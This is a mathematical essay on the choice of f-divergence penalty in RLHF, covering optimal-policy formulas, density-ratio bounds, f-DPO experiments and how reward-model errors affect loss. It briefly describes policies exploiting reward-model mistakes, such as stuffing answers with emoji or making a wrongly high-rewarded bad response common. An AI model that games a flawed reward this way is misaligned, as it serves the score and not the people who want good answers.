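# KL and other f-divergence penalties in RLHF: what the choice of penalty does to sample efficiency and reward over-optimisation

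## The training objective, the feedback and the measures of success

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to human preferences after its initial training. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Last, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Practitioners nearly always use the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty, which is one of a large family called f-divergences. The choice of f-divergence affects how many human comparisons the training needs and how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward.

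A language model is a policy π, which gives the probability π(a|x) of each possible response a to a prompt x. The reference policy π0 is the model before reward training, normally the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, and the penalty measures how far π is from π0.

Most of the proofs treat the whole response as a single choice. This makes RLHF a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one action (the response) and gets feedback on that action only. Prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution. A real model writes token by token, but for single-turn answers the simplification matters less than one might expect because implementations usually apply the reward model's score once, at the end of the completion, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The bandit setting leaves out conversations in which an early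 answer changes what the user asks next, although *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends its bandit result to multi-step problems. The number of possible responses is astronomical, so a guarantee that grew in proportion to it would be worthless. The useful theorems depend instead on how complicated the reward can be.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

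Annotators find it easier to compare two responses than to give one an absolute score (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*), so the typical data point is a prompt, two responses and a binary label marking the preferred one. Other kinds of feedback include ratings from 1 to 5 and right-or-wrong marks on mathematics problems with known answers (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*).

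To get from verdicts to a reward, most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,a), and that the chance of a person preferring a₁ to a₂ is the sigmoid of the reward difference:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = σ(r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward advantage of 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 88%. The reward model is trained by finding the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and the absolute level cannot be learned from comparisons.

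Theorists commonly scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale the best possible response is preferred to the worst only 73% of the time, so a single comparison carries little information. Two annotators judging such a pair would agree about 61% of the time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates of 68% and 72% from two early RLHF projects, so real comparisons look somewhat less noisy than a 0-to-1 reward scale allows. The 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues permits any upper bound on the reward.

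The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu and colleagues cover a more general model too, in which each pair of responses has its own preference probability, which need not come from a reward.

### The penalised objective

RLHF needs a penalty even when the reward captures human preferences exactly. Korbak and colleagues observe that, with such a reward, the policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, so the model gives the same answer every time. Imperfect rewards add a second problem. Human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the policy may drift towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, for instance by filling its answers with bold type or emoji.

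The penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − (1/η) · E[D_f(π‖π0)],

where the first average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the second over prompts. The regularisation parameter η is positive, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. As η shrinks towards zero the best policy approaches π0.

The f-divergence in the second term is

D_f(π‖π0) = E over a drawn from π0 of f(u), with u = π(a|x)/π0(a|x).

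The density ratio u is the probability that the trained model gives a response divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 3 means the trained model is three times as likely to give that response. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative and is zero when the two policies are identical.

The table lists the most relevant members of the family. The third column gives the curvature (the second derivative of f), which measures how quickly the penalty steepens as the ratio changes. The last column gives a worked example with two responses, in which π0 assigns each a probability of 0.5 and π assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. All logarithms are natural.

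| Penalty | f(u) | Curvature f''(u) | Toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) | u log u | 1/u | 0.37 |
| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | −log u | 1/u² | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | 1/(u(u+1)) | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared | (u−1)² | 2 | 0.64 |
| Mixed chi-squared | u log u + (u−1)² | 1/u + 2 | 1.01 |
| Total variation | ½\|u−1\| | 0, with a kink at u = 1 | 0.40 |

The toy values are a poor guide to which penalty is stricter, because changing η rescales any of them. Differences in the shape of f are harder to remove this way. Chi-squared and mixed chi-squared have a curvature of at least 2 at every ratio, so both are α-strongly convex (their curvature never falls below some α > 0). Under reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, the curvature falls towards zero as a response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference policy. Total variation has no curvature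 away from its kink.

### The reverse KL optimum

With the reverse KL penalty the best policy has a simple closed form:

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp(η r(x,a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the average of exp(η r(x,a)) under π0, makes the probabilities sum to one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so the marginal value r − (1/η)(log u + 1) must be the same for every response. Hence log u equals ηr plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula.

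Suppose π0 gives equal probability to two responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 73% at η = 1 and 98% at η = 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states explicitly that a response with zero probability under π0 stays at zero however high its reward. Other choices of f lead to different optimal policies, mostly with less convenient formulas.

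Substituting π* back into the objective gives, for each prompt,

J(π) = (1/η) · [log Z − KL(π‖π*)].

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence to π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with π0 as the prior and exp(ηr) as the evidence.

### Why reverse KL became the default

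Later RLHF systems use the KL penalty partly because earlier work did. Researchers used it to fine-tune language models from 2017 under names such as "KL-control", and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2.

Reverse KL is also easy to estimate because it is the average of log u over the policy's own responses, which training generates anyway. For each response, log u is a sum of differences in token log-probabilities, so training can subtract the penalty from the reward token by token. The chi-squared penalty involves u itself, a product of probability ratios over all the tokens, which can be extremely large or small for long responses.

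Solving the closed form for the reward gives r = (1/η)(log u + log Z), and in a Bradley–Terry comparison the log Z terms cancel. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this cancellation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Beyond Reverse KL* that a similar cancellation works for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and some other divergences, with f'(u) in place of log u. They looked for alternatives because reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning that it allows a policy to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, which tends to reduce diversity.

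*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a more theoretical argument for KL. It is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, a type of distance that suits constrained optimisation. This property is convenient, but it does not show that KL needs the least data or protects best against a faulty reward.

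A training run may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four ways of including a reverse KL estimate in training, using 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. Only one, subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, produces an unbiased gradient. Two of the others made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The fourth, popularised by the widely used GRPO algorithm, trained stably but does not optimise the intended objective. The theorems assume that the learner can maximise the stated objective exactly, so they may describe a given implementation only loosely.

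### Differences in notation, and a different problem

Conventions differ between papers. Many write the penalty with a coefficient β, which equals 1/η. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses η for the penalty coefficient, so a larger η means a stronger penalty in that paper. Some papers halve the chi-squared function, which has the same effect as doubling η. The order of the divergence's arguments also varies. Replacing f(u) with u·f(1/u) swaps them, which turns u log u into −log u. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also swaps the names of the two KL directions, listing −log u as "reverse" KL.

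Some papers use f-divergences to solve a different problem, which is easily confused with the penalised objective. In the penalised objective, D_f measures the distance from π to the starting point π0, and changing f changes which policy is best. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) instead fixes a target distribution, for example π0·exp(ηr)/Z, and trains the model to match it by minimising an f-divergence. If the model can represent the target exactly, every f gives the same answer. The choice matters only because real models cannot do so, and because some divergences are easier to minimise than others. Across the paper's thirteen tasks no single divergence was best, though Jensen–Shannon often gave a good balance between matching preferences and keeping the output diverse.

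The method of Han and colleagues also fits a target, which is the reverse KL optimum. Good benchmark results for a divergence used to fit a target are not evidence that it makes a good penalty, because fitting and penalising are the same problem only for reverse KL among the penalties in the table, by the identity above.

### How the theorems measure success

The basic measure of success is regularised suboptimality, J(π*) − J(π), which is how far a policy's reward-minus-penalty score falls below the best attainable score under the same f and η. For reverse KL it equals KL(π‖π*)/η, averaged over prompts. Zhao and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper on offline learning that this measure depends on the penalty. If η is tiny, π0 is nearly optimal by this measure, so a learner can succeed without learning much. Suboptimality under two different penalties is measured against two different optimal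 policies.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons or rated responses that suffices to bring this gap below a chosen ε with high probability. In offline learning, the learner has a fixed dataset collected beforehand. In online learning, it chooses which responses to show to annotators and updates its policy as it receives their feedback. Regret, the usual measure for online learning, is the sum of the gaps of all the policies the learner used over T rounds.

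Bandit learning without a penalty in the objective needs on the order of 1/ε² samples and has regret of order √T. Much of the theory concerns when a penalty yields a fast rate, meaning about 1/ε samples or regret that grows like log T. At ε = 0.01, a fast rate means 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants, which can be large.

These guarantees assume that the true reward is bounded and belongs to a function class the learner knows in advance. The learner's errors therefore come only from limited data, not from a reward model that cannot express what people want. The bounds depend on the size of the class through its covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within a distance ε of one of them at all prompts and responses. For rewards that are linear in d features, the logarithm of this number grows roughly like d·log(1/ε). Offline bounds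 may also depend on coverage, which is how well data from π0 represent the responses another policy would give.

Online bounds usually also contain the eluder dimension. It measures how often, over T rounds, two reward functions that nearly agree on all the earlier data can disagree on a new prompt and response. For linear rewards, it grows only logarithmically with T (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*).

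## How far each penalty lets a reward move the model

Under reverse KL, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(ηr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Other f-divergences give a similar formula with a different function in place of the exponential, and that function determines how much more likely a well-rewarded response can become.

### The optimal policy for a general f

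Fix a prompt and write each response's probability as π(a) = π0(a)·u(a). The learner chooses the ratios u(a) to maximise

Σ π0(a) · [u(a)·r(a) − f(u(a))/η],

while keeping every ratio non-negative and the total probability Σ π0(a)·u(a) equal to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles the second condition by acting as a price on probability. Once each unit of probability costs λ, the responses no longer compete with each other, and each ratio separately maximises u·(r − λ) − f(u)/η. Setting the derivative to zero gives

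f'(u) = η(r − λ).

If f is strictly convex, its derivative f' always increases and so has an inverse, h. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) · h(η(r(x,a) − λ(x))).

Raising λ lowers the ratios, so the total probability falls steadily and equals 1 at exactly one value of λ. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (Belousov and Peters, 2018) derives this solution for general reinforcement learning, with the policy from the previous update as the reference. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) proves a version that also covers chi-squared and other strictly convex penalties that can set a probability to zero. Both papers multiply the penalty by η, so their formulas contain 1/η where the formula here contains η.

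For reverse KL, f'(u) = log u + 1 and h(y) = exp(y − 1). The exponential turns the subtraction of λ into division by a constant, which gives the familiar formula with Z(x). This works only for reverse KL. Wang and colleagues start their derivation by writing the solution for every f as π0·h(ηr)/Z. For forward KL, where h(y) = −1/y, that expression gives a negative weight to every response with a positive reward. Their main theorem correctly uses an additive constant instead.

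The average of u under π0 is always 1, so adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f does not change the divergence. Any smooth f can therefore be adjusted so that f'(1) = 0, which gives h(0) = 1. This makes λ a threshold, with responses whose rewards are above λ becoming more likely than they were under π0 and responses whose rewards are below it becoming less likely. The threshold must lie between the lowest and highest rewards, because otherwise all the probabilities would rise together or fall together.

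### Two penalties that do not fit the formula

For total variation, the slope of f is −½ below u = 1 and +½ above it, so f' has no inverse, but the optimum is easy to find directly. Moving a small amount of probability from one response to another adds 1/η to the penalty per unit moved, regardless of how much has already moved. The optimum therefore moves all the probability from any response whose reward is more than 1/η below the highest reward, gives it to the best response, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model stays exactly at π0 when η is below 1, and some responses can disappear entirely when η is above 1.

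The chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to zero because f'(0) is finite. For half chi-squared, f(u) = ½(u − 1)², the derivative is u − 1, which equals −1 at u = 0. If η(r − λ) is below −1, no positive ratio solves f'(u) = η(r − λ) and the best ratio is zero, so the full solution is u = max(0, 1 + η(r − λ)). Under reverse KL, the derivative log u + 1 goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the marginal penalty for lowering a response's probability further grows without bound. The same is true of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon.

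When no response's probability falls to zero, the half chi-squared policy is linear in the reward. The threshold λ then equals r̄, the average reward under π0, and u = 1 + η(r − r̄). Belousov and Peters show that this linear form holds as long as the penalty coefficient exceeds the gap between the average reward and the worst one. For rewards in [0,1], any η below 1 satisfies this condition.

Setting probabilities to zero can do harm when the reward estimates are poor. In Belousov and Peters's grid-world experiments, penalties that allow zeros made learning erratic. They eliminated good actions whose estimated value was too low, and the learner never recovered because the reference moved with the policy, which made each zero permanent. RLHF normally keeps the reference π0 fixed, so a later reward model could bring an eliminated response back, but the policy would not produce that response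 in the meantime. A language model with an ordinary softmax output cannot reach exactly zero, so in practice training would keep pushing the response's probability down.

### The range of the density ratio

When f is scaled so that f'(1) = 0, λ lies between the lowest and highest rewards. For rewards in [0,1], η(r − λ) therefore lies between −η and η. Because h is increasing, every ratio lies between h(−η) and h(η), which gives the following limits for each penalty.

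| Penalty | f''(1) | Lower limit on u | Upper limit on u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 1 | 1 − η, or 0 if η > 1 | 1 + η |
| Mixed chi-squared, u log u + (u−1)² | 3 | e^(−η) | 1 + η/2 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | e^(−η) | e^η |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1/(1 + η) | 1/(1 − η) if η < 1, otherwise 1/π0(a) |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ | 1/(2e^η − 1) | 1/(2e^(−η) − 1) if η < 0.69, otherwise 1/π0(a) |

The limit 1/π0(a) applies only because a probability cannot exceed 1. If rewards range from 0 to R instead, ηR replaces η throughout. Wu and colleagues (2025) prove the reverse KL range, which is why their learner needs no exploration bonus. The table's limits for mixed chi-squared are slightly loose. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses half chi-squared plus KL and shows that the ratio is at most about 1 + ηR, a limit that is tight up to a constant factor. The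 corresponding limit under reverse KL is e^(ηR).

The upper limits differ so much because the penalties differ in their curvature, f''. For a response to become u times as likely as before, its reward must exceed λ by f'(u)/η, where f'(u) is the area under f'' from 1 to u. Multiplying a response's probability by 10 takes an excess reward of 9/η under half chi-squared, 2.3/η under reverse KL and 0.9/η under forward KL. Multiplying it by 1,000 takes 999/η, 6.9/η and 0.999/η respectively.

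With half chi-squared, the curvature is constant, so the reward needed to make a response u times as likely grows linearly with u. With reverse KL, the curvature is 1/u, so the required reward grows only like log u. With forward KL, the curvature is 1/u², whose integral from u = 1 to infinity is 1, so a response whose reward exceeds λ by nearly 1/η can become almost any number of times more likely.

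The same pattern holds in a family of power divergences that Latham and Moharrami and Belousov and Peters both study, with curvature u^(α−2). The family contains forward KL at α = 0, reverse KL at α = 1 and half chi-squared at α = 2. Its optimal ratio is

u = [1 + (α − 1)·η(r − λ)]^(1/(α−1)),

with the bracket set to zero if it is negative and α > 1. When α is above 1, the largest possible ratio grows like a power of η. At α = 1 it grows exponentially. Below 1, the upper limit disappears once η reaches 1/(1 − α).

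The order of the penalties reverses when u is small. Forward KL then has the highest curvature, so it best protects unlikely and badly rewarded responses. At η = 3, the worst response keeps at least a quarter of its original probability under forward KL, but it could keep as little as 5% under reverse KL, and half chi-squared may remove it entirely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes chi-squared as a more aggressive form of regularisation than KL, which is true only of responses that become more likely.

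### A worked example

Suppose η = 3, one response has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. The figures come from solving the formulas above, not from an experiment.

Under reverse KL, the good response has weight 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.201 and the others have a total weight of 0.99. The good response's new probability is therefore 0.201/1.191, or about 0.17.

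Under half chi-squared, the average reward under π0 is 0.01, so u = 1 + 3 × 0.99 = 3.97 for the rewarded response. Its probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.04, and the other responses keep 97% of their original probability.

Under forward KL, u = 1/(1 − η(r − λ)). Let m = 1 + 3λ, so that the probabilities sum to one when

0.01/(m − 3) + 0.99/m = 1.

The quadratic m² − 4m + 2.97 = 0 has one solution above 3, m = 3.0149, so the good response's probability is 0.01/(m − 3) = 0.01/0.0149, or about 0.67.

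The largest of the three results is 17 times the smallest, even though η, the reward and π0 are identical. The gap is wider for rarer responses. If a response has a reference probability of one in a billion, reverse KL raises it to about 20 in a billion and half chi-squared to 4 in a billion, while forward KL raises it to 0.67 again. When η is above 1 and only one response has reward 1, with every other reward 0, forward KL gives that response a probability of at least 1 − 1/η, however small its probability under π0. Forward KL can therefore make a rare good response common, but it can do the same for a bad response that receives a high reward by mistake.

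The order reverses when the good response starts out common, so no penalty in the group is the strictest in every situation. If π0 gives the good response a probability of 50%, η = 3 raises it to 86% under forward KL, 95% under reverse KL and 100% under half chi-squared. Half chi-squared gives only a small penalty for doubling a response's probability and removing its only competitor, whereas forward KL gives a large penalty for removing the competitor.

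### Comparing penalties on the same scale

Some differences between penalties come only from the scale of f. Multiplying f by a constant c has the same effect as dividing η by c. In the example above, full chi-squared gives a ratio of 2.5 where half chi-squared gives 4. A comparison at equal η can therefore reflect a difference in the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

The curvature at u = 1 provides a natural common scale. Close to the reference policy, any smooth f-divergence is approximately

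D_f(π‖π0) ≈ ½ f''(1) · E over a drawn from π0 of (u − 1)²,

which is half chi-squared multiplied by f''(1). As Belousov and Peters point out, all these penalties therefore give the same linear policy when the policy moves only a little. Its ratios are u ≈ 1 + η(r − r̄)/f''(1). If authors divide each f by its own f''(1), the penalties agree for small changes, and what remains is the effect of shape.

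The table applies this rescaling to the example. Each entry is the final probability of the only response with reward 1.

| Penalty, rescaled to f''(1) = 1 | Start 1%, η = 0.3 | Start 1%, η = 3 | Start one in a billion, η = 3 | Start 50%, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | 1.30% | 4.0% | 4 in a billion | 100% |
| Mixed chi-squared | 1.31% | 4.7% | 4.7 in a billion | 99% |
| Reverse KL | 1.35% | 17% | 20 in a billion | 95% |
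| Jensen–Shannon | 1.38% | 72% | 71% | 92% |
| Forward KL | 1.42% | 67% | 67% | 86% |

The choice of penalty hardly matters at η = 0.3, but at η = 3 the penalties behave quite differently, and no rescaling makes them match in every column. Total variation is left out because it has no curvature at u = 1 to rescale.

Published comparisons do not always make this adjustment. Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper on f-divergences compares the constants in its bounds for u log u (reverse KL), u log u − log u and u log u + (u − 1)². These functions have curvatures of 1, 2 and 3 at u = 1, so at the same η the last penalty is three times as strong as reverse KL near π0. That extra strength could account for part of any advantage it shows.

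Penalties can also be compared after tuning η separately for each, as a developer usually will, instead of at equal f''(1). This can remove much of the difference between them. For a given prompt, the optimal ratio depends only on the response's reward. If the reward is simply right or wrong, each prompt therefore has just two ratios, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. On a single prompt, every smooth penalty then gives the same sequence of policies as η increases, but reaches each policy at a different η. In the first example, half chi-squared at η = 16 gives the same 17% as reverse KL at η = 3.

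When many prompts share a single η, the choice of f matters even if rewards only mark answers right or wrong. At η = 3, half chi-squared raises accuracy to 100% on prompts where the model started at 50%, but only to 4% where it started at 1%. Forward KL raises accuracy to 86% and 67% on the same prompts. With graded rewards, f also determines how probability is divided among good, mediocre and bad answers to the same prompt.

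### f-DPO

Wang and colleagues put this family to practical use early on with f-DPO, which extends DPO to penalties other than reverse KL. Solving the optimality condition for the reward gives r = f'(u)/η + λ. The threshold λ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the reward difference between two responses is

r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₂) = (1/η) · [f'(u₁) − f'(u₂)].

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model expresses the probability that a person prefers a₁ in terms of the policy alone. Training then maximises the probability of the observed choices without calculating λ.

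The substitution works only if the reward can be recovered from the policy, which rules out pure chi-squared and total variation. Under pure chi-squared, two bad responses with different rewards can both have a ratio of zero. Under total variation, many different rewards leave the ratio at exactly 1. Huang and colleagues wanted the upper limit that chi-squared provides, so they added a KL term to keep every probability positive. The resulting method is DPO with log u replaced by u + log u. The weight on the KL term can be any positive number up to 1 without changing their guarantee, because the term is needed only to make the substitution valid.

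Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy, at 67.2%, and the least diverse output. Jensen–Shannon had 66.8% accuracy and slightly more diversity. Forward KL had the most diverse output but only 54.3% accuracy. The diversity results fit the lower limits above, since forward KL preserves more of the probability of poorly rewarded responses.

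The forward KL loss may also have low accuracy because making a preferred answer more likely can raise its implied reward only by a limited amount. Its f'(u) is −1/u, which rises only from −1 to 0 as the answer goes from its original probability to an unlimited multiple of it. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 (η = 10, the value in the paper's film-review experiments), this adds at most 0.1 to the implied reward, whereas reverse KL sets no upper limit. A reward advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a preference probability of 52.5%, so to fit a strong human preference, the model must make the rejected answer much less likely.

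The film-review experiments used GPT-2-large to compare f-DPO with PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm. For a given divergence from π0, f-DPO reached a higher reward under each penalty, even though PPO trained on the true reward. PPO also became unstable when Wang and colleagues subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward, because these penalties varied much more from response to response than reverse KL. Making the penalty a separate loss term helped. All the f-DPO runs used a coefficient of 0.1, but at the same coefficient the Jensen–Shannon penalty is half as strong near π0 as the others, so the comparison between penalties mixes the effects of scale and shape.

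## Why a curved penalty makes small reward errors cheap

The formulas for the optimal policy use the true reward r*. In practice the learner has only an estimate r̂, fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and it uses the policy π̂ that would be optimal if r̂ were correct. The error on response a is Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r*(a). The number of comparisons the learner needs depends on the loss, which is how much these errors lower the policy's penalised score. Without a penalty, the loss can be as large as the error itself. With a curved penalty, the loss is proportional to the square of the error once the error is small. The formulas below give the loss for one prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the full loss.

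### Errors without a penalty

Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.45, and the learner overestimates the worse one by 0.06. A learner that only maximises reward switches entirely to the worse response and loses 0.05. If the true gap were 0.005 and the error 0.006, it would lose 0.005. An error smaller than the gap causes no loss, but a worst-case guarantee must cover problems in which the gap is just below the error, so the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

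If we add a reverse KL penalty with η = 3, and π0 gives the two responses equal probability, the error of 0.06 lowers the better response's probability from 54% to 49% and the penalised score by about 0.0014. The error of 0.006 lowers the score by about 0.000014. This loss is a hundred times smaller because the error is ten times smaller and also shifts the probabilities about ten times less.

### The loss as the gap between a curve and its tangent

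Let V(r) be the best penalised score that any policy could reach if the reward were r:

V(r) = max over π of [Σ π(a)·r(a) − D_f(π‖π0)/η].

In their 2025 paper on offline learning, Zhao and colleagues base their proof for strongly convex penalties on V, the convex conjugate of the penalty, because this approach works even when the optimal policy has no convenient formula.

The argument needs two properties of V. It is convex, because it is the maximum of many functions that are each linear in r. Its slope with respect to r(a) is π_r(a), the probability that the optimal policy for r gives to response a. This is because a small increase in r(a) raises the score by π_r(a) times that increase, and the resulting change in the policy has no first-order effect on the score, since the policy was already optimal.

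The learner's policy π̂ scores V(r̂) under the estimated reward. To get its true score, replace r̂ with r*, which changes the score by Σ π̂(a)·(r*(a) − r̂(a)). The loss is therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) = V(r*) − [V(r̂) + Σ π̂(a)·(r*(a) − r̂(a))].

Since π̂ is the slope of V at r̂, the expression in square brackets is the tangent to V at r̂, evaluated at r*. The loss is the height of V above this tangent at r*, known as the Bregman divergence of V.

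Near the point of contact, a smooth curve rises above its tangent in proportion to the square of the distance from that point, while a curve with a kink can rise in proportion to the distance itself. Without a penalty, V(r) is the highest reward, which has a kink wherever two responses tie for it. A total variation penalty also leaves kinks in V, at the points where a response's probability falls to zero all at once, so a small reward error near one of them can cause a loss proportional to the error.

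### How far the policy moves when the reward changes

The curvature of V depends on how strongly the optimal policy responds to a change in the reward. The optimal ratios satisfy f'(u) = η(r − λ). If each reward changes by a small amount dr(a), differentiating both sides gives f''(u)·du = η(dr − dλ), so each probability changes by

dπ(a) = η·w(a)·(dr(a) − dλ), where w(a) = π0(a)/f''(u(a)).

The probabilities still sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. This makes dλ the average of the reward changes, weighted by w. If every reward rises by the same amount, the policy does not change. This is useful because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward.

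The weight w(a) measures how sensitive a response's probability is to its reward. High curvature makes the weight small, so the policy moves less for the same change in reward.

To get from the weights to the loss, let the estimate drift gradually from r* to r̂, so that at stage t, between 0 and 1, it equals r* + tΔ. As t increases, the policy moves probability towards the overestimated responses at the rate η·w(a)·(Δ(a) − Δ̄), where Δ̄ is the weighted average error. At stage t the learner overvalues a unit of probability on response a by tΔ(a). Multiplying these quantities and adding over responses shows that the loss grows at the rate ηt·Σ w(a)(Δ(a) − Δ̄)². Since t averages ½ between 0 and 1, the total is

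J(π*) − J(π̂) = (η/2) · Σ w(a)·(Δ(a) − Δ̄)²,

with the weights taken at some reward between r* and r̂. This equation is exact. For small errors the weights at r* give a good approximation, but the weights can change a great deal over a large error.

The chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to zero. Such a response has no weight until an error is large enough to raise its probability above zero, and then its weight jumps. In that case, the sum on the right is averaged over the path from r* to r̂ instead of evaluated at a single reward.

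### What the weights are for each penalty

Substituting each penalty's curvature gives the weights in the table. The last three columns show a response's weight relative to its reference probability π0(a) when its probability has fallen tenfold, stayed the same, or risen tenfold.

| Penalty | Weight w(a) | w/π0 at u = 0.1 | w/π0 at u = 1 | w/π0 at u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half chi-squared | π0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
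| Full chi-squared | π0/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed chi-squared | π0·u/(1 + 2u) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL | π | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | π + π²/π0 | 0.11 | 2 | 110 |
| Forward KL | π²/π0 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Under reverse KL the weights are the policy's probabilities, so the loss is η/2 times the variance of the reward error over the policy's responses. This policy is optimal for a reward between the true one and the estimate, so it favours responses whose reward the learner has overestimated, and errors on those responses get more weight.

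Under half chi-squared the weights are the reference probabilities, and they stay the same however far the policy moves, unless a response reaches zero. More generally, if f is α-strongly convex then every weight is at most π0(a)/α, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2α) · E over a drawn from π0 of Δ(a)².

The right-hand side does not involve the trained policy, so the reward estimate only needs to be accurate on average over the reference model's responses. This is why the offline guarantee for strongly convex penalties does not depend on coverage.

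Forward KL requires the most accurate reward estimates for responses that become much more likely. If a response becomes 100 times more likely, its weight is 10,000 times its reference probability under forward KL, 100 times under reverse KL, and less than half its reference probability under mixed chi-squared. Forward KL gives the smallest weights in the table to responses that become much less likely, so errors on those responses matter less than under the other penalties.

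### How earlier proofs lost the square

At first, proofs about the KL-penalised objective gave no better rate than ordinary bandit learning. Zhao and colleagues review the standard argument in their 2024 analysis, citing *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* as an example. It begins by observing that π̂ scores at least as well as π* under the estimated reward, which leads to

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ (π*(a) − π̂(a))·(r*(a) − r̂(a)).

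The right-hand side of this step equals the loss plus the loss from using r* if r̂ were the true reward. For small errors the two are nearly equal, so the bound is only about twice the loss. The next step of the proofs loses the quadratic dependence on the error, because it replaces the difference between π* and π̂ with a bound on the size of each. This leaves an average of |Δ|, which is linear in the error.

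In the previous section's example, one response has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the penalty is reverse KL with η = 3. If the learner estimates the good response's reward as 1.1, its probability rises from 17% to 21%. The right-hand side above is the change in probability times the reward error, 0.046 × 0.1 = 0.0046, and the true loss is 0.0024. Adding the two probabilities instead of subtracting them would make the right-hand side 0.038.

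The linear bound still matters when η is large, meaning the penalty is weak. If no error exceeds δ in size, the inequality above limits the loss to 2δ under any penalty. Under reverse KL, the weights sum to one and the variance of the error is at most δ², so the loss is also at most ηδ²/2. This squared bound is smaller than the linear one only when δ is below 4/η. At η = 3, that covers every possible error for rewards between 0 and 1, but at η = 100 it requires errors below 0.04. With a weak penalty, the squared bound therefore improves on the linear one only after the learner has estimated the reward quite accurately.

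### The same result in three papers

The 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues covers the reverse KL case. They write the loss in terms of log Z, differentiate it with respect to the reward error, and conclude that the loss is η times the variance of Δ under an intermediate policy. The identity above has η/2 instead. The factors differ because their proof evaluates the rate of growth at a single stage γ between 0 and 1, which gives ηγ times the variance, but the lemma as stated omits γ. For small errors, the stated value is therefore about twice the true loss. The inequality that the rest of their paper relies on is still correct, since γ is at most 1. They also drop the weighted mean, which replaces the variance with the larger average of Δ².

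A similar factor of two appears in the offline paper by Zhao and colleagues because they leave out the ½ in the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. Their bound for strongly convex penalties is η/α times the average squared error, twice what the identity gives. They also bound the second derivative of V by the inverse of the penalty's second derivative, which amounts to ignoring Δ̄.

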